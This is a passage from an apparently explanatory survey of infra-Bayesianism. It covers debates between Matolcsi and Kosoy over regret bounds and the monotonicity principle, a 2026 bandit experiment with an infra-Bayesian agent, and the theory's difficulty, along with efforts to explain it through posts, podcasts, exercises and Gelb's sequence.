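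The story relies on the same gap as the law about multiples of 4. Low regret requires the agent to do about as well as the worst case under its laws. Unexplained luck has already put the agent ahead of that standard, so it can burn its hand and still have low regret. Matolcsi concedes that the story is somewhat unfair, since the problem disappears if some law explains most of the good events. But he doesn't know which laws would be detailed enough to explain these events and still fit inside an agent much smaller than its world.

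One proposed repair is to add laws under which the stove burns and the agent's average loss from everything else is at most c, for many values of c. If the agent does better than the worst case, it will learn that one of these laws holds, and this will explain its luck. Matolcsi rejects this repair because he sees no workable way to define the average. A law could use a fixed period, for example by requiring at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, but an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations would break every such law.

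The average could instead cover the agent's whole life, weighted by its discount factor γ. The law would then depend on γ, and learnability would fail. Matolcsi's example is a law under which the stove burns the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. An agent with discount factor γ has an effective lifetime of about 1/(1 − γ) turns, so to test the law it would have to spend half its life burning its hand, however long that life is. If the limit were fixed at 10,000 burns, a sufficiently patient agent could test the law with little loss.

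Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove to explore. It considers hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good, and it has to test them to learn anything. Chemists who mixed substances for no obvious reason may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring and already knew that the stove burns. He found it strange that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that the agent would act on this knowledge.

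Kosoy then accepted that a regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural learning algorithm would not do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follows the best policy for it, so it touches the stove only if doing so is part of the best policy for some plausible hypothesis. This argument works if the policy is sensible, but Kosoy gave an example in which a foolish policy is also optimal under the theory. In the example, observation p carries no loss and observation q a loss of 1, while action a adds no loss and action b adds 0.1. If the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the observations, the policy "play a, but play b after seeing p" is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent, because in the worst case p never appears.

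Kosoy suggested requiring policies that stay optimal when a little noise is added. Noise makes p appear occasionally, so the foolish policy loses 0.1 each time and only "always play a" passes. But Kosoy soon found a problem. A broad law and a narrower one can both be true of the same environment, and under the narrower law b might be what causes p, so there may be no policy that is optimal under both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never finish learning that the stove always burns, and may have to keep checking.

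Matolcsi is therefore right about what the bounds prove. On his question about which laws an agent could hold, Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that a rich but computationally manageable prior exists, because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can perform well across many domains. Nobody has yet found such a prior for infra-Bayesian agents.

### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi's most serious objection concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's values depend on which computations the universe runs. Under the monotonicity principle, the agent acts as if no event had negative value. Running more computations can never make things worse, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and creating a separate world full of suffering is never a loss. Such an agent would create a new person and torture them for a hundred years if doing so got a child an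 ice cream, because the ice cream has some value and the torture counts as zero.

The principle follows from how the theory determines which computations are running. Marcus Ogren explains in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) that in the original version, every hypothesis allows that all computations might be running somewhere. Murphy can therefore assume that every terrible computation is already running, so the agent cannot add to the harm by running one. Murphy will not assume the same of good computations, so the agent still gains from running those.

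Kosoy regards the principle as a serious problem. One possible defence is that resources are probably finite, so an agent that creates suffering gives up the chance to create happiness instead. Matolcsi finds this inadequate, because the agent might still force everyone on Earth into labour camps if this helped it to reach slightly more of the universe and fill it with happy computations. Once it had run all the ordinary pleasures, it might also want the new experience of being rescued from a torture chamber, and assign no negative value to the torture. He would not trust such an agent with power, and for this reason he considers physicalism a failed framework, although he finds its questions more interesting than those of the rest of the theory.

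In April 2023, Matolcsi argued that the problem extends beyond physicalism. His argument assumes that a second, identical copy of an experience matters less than the first. If one person suffers and a perfect duplicate suffers in exactly the same way, many people would not call this twice as bad. Suppose the badness of N identical torments grows as log N. One more then adds

log(N + 1) − log N ≈ 1/N

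which is close to nothing when N is huge. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it has no information about, such as the insides of quarks, so it may assume that they already contain an enormous number of copies of any torment it could cause. It makes no such assumption about ice creams. A Bayesian would have no reason to expect more hidden copies of the torture than of the ice cream, and would refuse the trade.

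Kosoy answered that this follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes this assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when an agent moves to a more detailed picture of the world. Kosoy conjectured that these properties matter for learning, but did not know whether they were necessary. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent can have laws that limit what is hidden inside quarks, so the argument does not prove that every infra-Bayesian agent must ignore suffering. Designers would still have to choose the agent's laws about unobservable places very carefully, because no observation would correct a mistake.

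Matolcsi asked in a review for a version of physicalism without the requirement, and Ogren supplied one about two years later. The new definitions keep only those possibilities in which as few computations are running as the agent's beliefs about the physical world allow, plus whatever is needed to keep the hypothesis consistent. Murphy can no longer simply assume that every torment is already happening, so the agent can count another one as a real loss. The new definitions do not settle the broader argument about copies, which depends on what an agent assumes about the parts of the world it cannot see.

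### The first working agents

Until 2026, the debate was almost entirely about theorems and thought experiments. In May of that year, Aryal and colleagues, a group of 15 in the SPAR research mentoring programme, reported on the first small infra-Bayesian learning agent. Their most informative experiment used a bandit problem with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The arms have only these rewards in a "safe" world, but in a "risky" world the 0.7 arm is also a trap that occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000.

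The Bayesian agent assigned a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about this and ordinary probabilities for everything else. Both agents were greedy, meaning they always chose the arm that looked best at that moment.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
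| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one when its prior was correct, but far worse when its prior was badly wrong. Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent explores by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses, barely helped with the wrong prior, and the catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

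In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a median regret of 39.6 means about 99 such pulls, nearly every round. The agent avoided the better arm because that arm would be the trap in a risky world. The worse arm behaves identically in both kinds of world, so pulling it could never show the agent that its world was safe.

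This is good evidence that the agent is robust to a badly weighted prior, but it is not evidence about non-realizability, because the Bayesian agent had the true world among its hypotheses but gave it too little probability.

The other experiments are mostly checks that the program works. With a single a-measure, the agent's choices matched a Bayesian agent's exactly. In a test of Knightian uncertainty, one arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could change both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average payout of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range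 would also have chosen the second arm.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent took one box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy for the payoffs used. But the programmers had given it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

These problems are all stateless, so an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. The program handles only small sets of hypotheses, and its regret grows linearly, so the average loss per round does not shrink with experience. Kosoy's theorems guarantee regret that grows like √T for some classes of laws, but nobody has yet shown an agent that achieves this in a complex environment.

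### Ideal agents and trained networks

Even a complete theory of infra-Bayesian agents would help with alignment only if real AI systems resembled them. Matolcsi uses chess to illustrate how such a theory might help. Nobody can predict how Garry Kasparov or the program AlphaZero will play by examining a brain or a neural network, but both approximate minimax, the ideal procedure that searches every line of play to the end. One can prove that minimax will not fall for a beginner's trap such as scholar's mate, and so expect that strong players won't either. Kosoy guesses that infra-Bayesian theory could offer similar insights into powerful AI systems if researchers treat them as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents.

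Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be close enough to any ideal for this to work. He compares them to Napoleon, who pursued fairly consistent goals and sometimes changed his mind when the evidence changed. He argues that a precise account of how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would not have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements, or helped a schoolteacher raise him to be more peaceful. Matolcsi expects advanced AI to be a collection of rough heuristics, as Napoleon was, but more alien.

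The chess analogy depends on a clear goal and on players who are very good at reaching it. Whether a trained network resembles an infra-Bayesian agent is an empirical question. The experiments so far cannot answer it because they used agents programmed to be infra-Bayesian.

Kosoy's plan does not depend entirely on this resemblance. Designers might build an AI on principles they understand, but Matolcsi expects poorly understood training methods to produce transformative AI before anyone finds a replacement for them. Designers might also develop the mathematics of deep learning until they can say which ideal a network approximates. Matolcsi supports this work, but he suspects that even a successful theory would describe something very different from an ideal agent.

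Other critics accept that infra-Bayesian agents solve certain puzzles but question what the solutions explain. One reader of Matolcsi's review argued that the Nirvana trick only produces the result its designers built into it, since they could just as well have crossed out the cases they wanted Murphy to avoid. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory do not need the trick, and that the more important point is about learning. In repeated games that resemble Newcomb's problem, a classical reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best achievable reward, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it as long as the game is pseudocausal.

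Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, raised a subtler version of this concern with a puzzle called Troll Bridge. In the puzzle, a troll will blow up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. An agent that reasons about its own proofs can then convince itself not to cross, even though the bridge is safe. Demski thought an infra-Bayesian agent might well handle the puzzle, because learning eventually eliminates hypotheses that lead to bad results, but an observer would still not know what the correct reasoning was.

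Kosoy asked for a case in which an infra-Bayesian agent does badly because it does not respect logic. Demski had no example and was not claiming the agent was defective. He also did not think it very likely that alignment requires this kind of insight. His objection therefore does not count against infra-Bayesianism as a source of guarantees. It matters more to people who hope the theory will explain good reasoning.

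Time is another concern. In spring 2025, after forecasts that AI might transform the world within about two years, Demski listed infra-Bayesianism among the possible foundations for a safer technology that AI companies could adopt. He noted that the theory existed but that implementing it would be entirely new work. Another researcher replied that any version able to compete with large language models would probably be a change to their fine-tuning that made them more cautious in unfamiliar situations, and that most of the theorems would not carry over to such a system. He did not expect results about environments without traps to help anyone build a safe language-model agent.

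Kosoy answered that making language-model agents safer was not a promising route to aligned AI, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can judge which routes are. Kosoy did not expect any method to reduce the risk much within two years, but thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. Kosoy also declined to discuss approximate implementations in public, saying the information could be dangerous. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a practical version is possible.

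Another participant in the discussion thought the work could be worthwhile even if little time remained, because AI systems may soon do much of alignment research and an unfinished theory would give them a direction that people had chosen. Demski replied that a few ideas for an AI to elaborate are worth much less than an alternative that is nearly ready to use. GPT-6 Astra's improvement to Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound is an early example of AI help with alignment research, on a problem they had already defined and partly solved.

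## Why it is hard to learn and what has been done about it

Only a handful of people have studied infra-Bayesianism closely enough to take part in these arguments. In early 2023, Matolcsi reported Kosoy's estimate that three people in the world fully understood the original sequence of posts. Matolcsi wrote that after three months of reading and thinking about the theory, he had not come close to understanding it in detail.

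### What readers report

In their 2020 introduction, Kosoy and Appel warn that the posts are "a tower of novel concepts" that nobody could read in one sitting. Appel had originally wanted to simplify Kosoy's scattered notes on incomplete models by gathering them into one short post, but the mathematics did not work out as expected, and the two spent five months building something much larger.

In March 2022, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone who could explain the theory better. Demski considered the theory very promising, but several people had told him that they "bounced off" the existing posts, and he was tempted to call this a nearly universal experience. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still could not use the ideas confidently in his own research.

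The replies to Demski were similar. One reader gave up after four posts, still unable to say in words what an inframeasure was (it is an infradistribution before rescaling). Someone offered a good short explanation but had forgotten the reason for the special update rule, and left a bracketed note in its place. Kosoy supplied the reason, which is dynamic consistency. A reader with a mathematics background had also given up, and pointed out that it is hard to tell whether the effort is worthwhile before knowing what the theory is about.

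Forum scores fit these accounts, though they are weak evidence. The *Infra-Bayesianism* page on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site, lists the 2020 introduction with about 111 points, the second post with 41 and the third with 22. Points count votes rather than readers, and some people may vote for an introduction without intending to read further. Long technical posts can also score well, as Kosoy's 2021 post on physicalism did with 115 points and an estimated reading time of 42 minutes. Demski's advertisement has 130 points and a beginners' video series from the same year has 140, so many people at least wanted an explanation.

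### Where the difficulty comes from

Infra-Bayesianism is hard to learn partly because of its mathematics. Demski's advertisement lists topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis as the main fields. Adam Shimi, who wrote a guide to the posts in January 2021, had to switch between twenty Wikipedia pages and still had trouble with the more abstract parts.

Shimi showed how much simpler things become if there are only finitely many possible outcomes. An a-measure is then a short list of numbers, with one weight for each outcome plus the stored value. Suppose there are two outcomes with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and the stored value is 0.4. A plan that returns 1 in the first outcome and 0.5 in the second is worth

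0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8

and an infradistribution gives the plan the lowest such value in its set. This is school arithmetic. But an agent that acts forever has infinitely many possible histories, so a finite list is not enough. Kosoy and Appel then need topology to say what it means for a set of measures to be closed, and functional analysis to treat each measure as a point in an infinite-dimensional space.

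The 2020 posts also define more than most readers need. Their basic object is the sa-measure, an a-measure in which some weights may be negative as long as the stored value is large enough to offset them. Kosoy and Appel explain that negative weights appear only in intermediate steps and can otherwise be ignored, but newcomers encounter them long before any result about learning. Physicalism is even harder, because its definitions use probability distributions and convex sets built on sets of sets of computations. Matolcsi found it a huge struggle to calculate even the simplest toy example.

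Meanwhile, the theory kept changing. Belief functions became laws, infra-POMDPs became supra-POMDPs, and rewards became losses, so newer texts describe an agent that minimises its worst-case loss instead of maximising its worst-case reward. These are mostly changes of convention, but a reader who moves between old and new posts has to keep reversing signs. A co-author later remarked that the third post had aged much worse than the second.

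The material is also scattered. The first three posts of the 2020 sequence take an estimated 82 minutes to read, and the proofs fill five more posts that take another 153 minutes. Some results first appeared in comments. For example, Kosoy announced regret bounds for a class of bandits in a reply to Demski's advertisement, well before publishing the paper that proves them.

Shimi thought that Kosoy and Appel were good at giving intuitions for individual ideas but left many connections implicit or mentioned them only in passing. For example, they don't state explicitly in the third post that the sets of a-measures it uses are infradistributions, the main objects of the second post. Shimi's guide also begins with assumptions from Kosoy's research agenda that readers of the posts might miss, including the view that alignment needs mathematical guarantees. Readers who reject that view have little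 reason to learn the theory's technical definitions.

A comment by Kosoy suggests that some of the difficulty was avoidable. Kosoy doubted a reader's claim that the theory needed its more general objects, with their good update rule, to obtain guarantees in worlds too complex to compute. Kosoy thought that good learning algorithms mattered more in practice, and was also unsure how general the objects had to be. Early work on learning pointed to a class even narrower than credal sets, while physicalism seemed to work better with a different class that goes beyond credal sets.

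The regret bounds that Kosoy, Appel and Pathak have proved since then support this view. The hypotheses in these results use credal sets, and sometimes only linear equations. Readers who mainly want to know what infra-Bayesian agents can guarantee can therefore skip the hardest definitions from 2020, although the proofs are still demanding. Those definitions are still needed to understand dynamically consistent updating or physicalism, where more of the difficulty comes from the subject itself.

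### Readings, podcasts and exercises

Kosoy and Appel first tried a group reading on a Discord server, where they answered questions and hoped to find collaborators. Podcasts reached people who were not ready for the posts. Shah credited AXRP's March 2021 interview with finally making the sequence clear enough to summarise, and a commenter on Demski's advertisement recalled that the interview was probably the first explanation they had not given up on. Filan meant the interview to provide context for the posts, not to replace them. A second AXRP interview, in April 2022, reviewed the basics before turning to physicalism.

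Appel wanted people to learn the theory well enough to prove something new, which takes much more than understanding a summary. In his review of the 2020 introduction, he described a "living textbook" that would explain everything from scratch and be updated as the theory developed. He had already written exercises for it, but he wanted people to test them first, and few had worked through them all.

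Appel, Parker and Garrod published the first exercise sheet, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, in September 2022. They argued that people who want to develop their own proofs can get only so far by reading, so the sheet guides readers through inventing most of the basic theory themselves. In February 2023, Matolcsi advised newcomers to wait for a textbook, which he had heard might be only months away. LessWrong's list, which runs to December 2025, contains neither a textbook nor a second sheet.

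Demski wanted the person he hired to help with a textbook and exercises, and to write new explanations from the ground up. Readers suggested other formats, including a wiki that many people could improve and a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages, more precise than the podcast but much shorter than the posts. When someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire and any published work, the entire reply was "Yes", so it is unclear which later explanations came out of the job.

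### The bounty and the distillations

In March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a prize for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in terms of game theory. His *$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023) describes an infra-Bayesian agent as an ordinary Bayesian playing a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the environment. The adversary can choose at random between environments, which is why the set of environments is convex. Wentworth complained that the existing posts never mentioned game theory, though they rederived a good deal of it in "unnecessarily-abstract language".

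This reading has some support. A commenter recalled Kosoy saying in person that the game-theoretic view basically works, and Kosoy has pointed out that a 2020 paper on zero-sum games by Tian and colleagues can be read as proving a regret bound for an infra-Bayesian problem. But describing the game explains only the decision rule. Finding out which laws an agent can learn, and how quickly, still requires proving regret bounds like those of Tian and colleagues.

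Other people added $980 to Wentworth's $500. No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked, but Matolcsi received 75% of the pool, or $1,110, for *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023). Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation so far, and the only introduction that used a significantly different framing from the original. It uses almost no mathematics and presents Murphy as a malevolent deity who can read the agent's mind but must obey a law that the agent has to discover.

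Telling the story this way has a drawback. Appel had earlier told a confused reader that reasoning about Murphy in words was a serious mistake because it blurs very different hypotheses, and had urged the reader to write down the set of distributions instead. A reading group that discussed Matolcsi's post pictured the agent and Murphy taking turns, as in a board game, and asked what convexity was for. Matolcsi answered that Murphy gains nothing from mixing the distributions in a set, because the worst mixture is no worse than the worst single distribution. So the theory can include all the mixtures from the start.

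Other writers have explained the theory at different levels of difficulty. Thomas Larsen's May 2022 distillation focuses on realizability and decision theory, and Matolcsi recommended it to beginners. Another post from that month applies the update rule to a concrete example, and its author found that updates can become extremely sensitive to outliers. *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2023) is meant to be about as difficult as a high-school probability class and includes exercises, but the author posted it "80%-baked", with incomplete answers.

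In August 2023, Lorxus posted a redistillation of about 12,000 words. One reader objected that hardly anyone would start reading it without knowing what the theory promised, and wrote a short pitch in the comments. The reader's example was a person who is at least 10% confident that it will rain tomorrow and at least 75% confident that it won't, but has no opinion about whether the chance of rain is 15% or 20%. When another reader asked for a plainer version, Lorxus wondered whether it still made sense to write one, because the foundations had changed so much. Larsen's distillation was also out of date, since it used rewards where newer work uses losses.

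### Courses and Gelb's sequence

More recently, Kosoy has put effort into teaching. LessWrong lists Kosoy's video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda, from October 2024, and an online course in learning theory, announced in January 2025. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a page of short notes, links to calls for mentees in 2025 and 2026. In one of the notes, Kosoy argues that informative writing should be easy to skim, partly so that readers can judge whether it deserves closer attention, but the 2020 posts are very hard to skim.

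The most complete replacement for them is Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a five-part sequence. Kosoy and Appel's introduction now opens with a note that its notation is obsolete and that beginners should read Gelb instead.

Gelb starts with the motivation in part one, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which explains non-realizability and gives the betting example with Bob and Ingrid. Part two covers classical reinforcement learning, including policies, regret, traps and learnability, without any infra-Bayesian ideas. In part three, Gelb generalises these concepts using only credal sets, so readers can compare each new definition with one they already know.

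Part four applies this to decision processes in which Murphy chooses how the state changes. One use is to simplify a large problem by grouping its states. The agent no longer models what happens inside each group but keeps a performance guarantee for the full problem. Gelb also gives a method for computing the best policy over a finite number of steps and explains the connection with games, as Wentworth had wanted. Objects more general than credal sets first appear in part five, where they are immediately useful for Newcomb's problem and similar problems.

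By LessWrong's estimates, Gelb's five parts take 79 minutes to read, about as long as the first three posts of 2020. The separate proofs take 24 minutes, compared with 153 for the old ones. Gelb's sequence is shorter partly because it covers less, and some results are still available only in the old sequence. Votes also fall from 57 points for part one to 16 for part five, so the most general material may still have the smallest audience.

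Nobody has measured how many people have learned the theory from Gelb's explanation or any of the others. The small learning agent that Aryal and colleagues programmed in 2026 is one sign that newcomers can now use the theory.

### Whether opacity counts against the theory

A theory that few people can check may contain unnoticed mistakes, or turn out to be a familiar idea in difficult notation. Praise for it is also hard to interpret. One reviewer of the 2020 introduction called the sequence a favourite among that year's work on the foundations of agency, and added, "I say this without actually understanding it." A contributor to Wentworth's prize, however, reported being told by someone who had looked closely at the theory that it might not be very insightful.

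Difficulty can also make a theory look more powerful than it is. A group of young researchers asked Matolcsi whether it was now feasible to combine several competing scientific theories in a single infra-Bayesian model. He concluded that people believe the theory has more results than it does. To make its record clearer, he suggested distinguishing internal results, which improve understanding of the theory's own objects, from external results, which answer questions people were already asking, as when complex analysis helped to prove the prime number theorem. He counted little besides the work on Newcomb's problem as external.

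Kosoy agreed only in part, arguing that if the original question is how to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, then infra-Bayesian agents are part of the answer and not just a tool for finding it. Kosoy accepted that regret bounds for bandits are useful only as very simple models, but considered them possible steps towards much stronger bounds. This position is reasonable for someone already committed to the programme. A newcomer deciding whether to spend months on it needs results whose importance is clear to outsiders, and Matolcsi's distinction is more useful for that decision.

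The main reply to the argument from opacity is that new mathematics is usually hard. One reader of Demski's advertisement was puzzled by the lack of textbooks and conference talks until they realised that the posts were original research, explained almost for the first time. They also pointed out that Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs dates from the 1980s and took decades to become widely understood. Outsiders can also find real weaknesses if they put in the time, as Matolcsi did with the monotonicity principle. Morgan Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared Demski's advertisement with a forum for category theorists, hoping they might notice flaws in the theory's abstractions.

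Journal and conference reviewers have since examined some of the regret bounds, so the theory's central claims about learning are now much less likely to rest on an unnoticed error. But reviewers of a paper on bandits only have to decide whether its theorems are correct and interesting to learning theorists, not whether they will help align an AI. Few of the people with opinions on whether they will help have worked through the mathematics.
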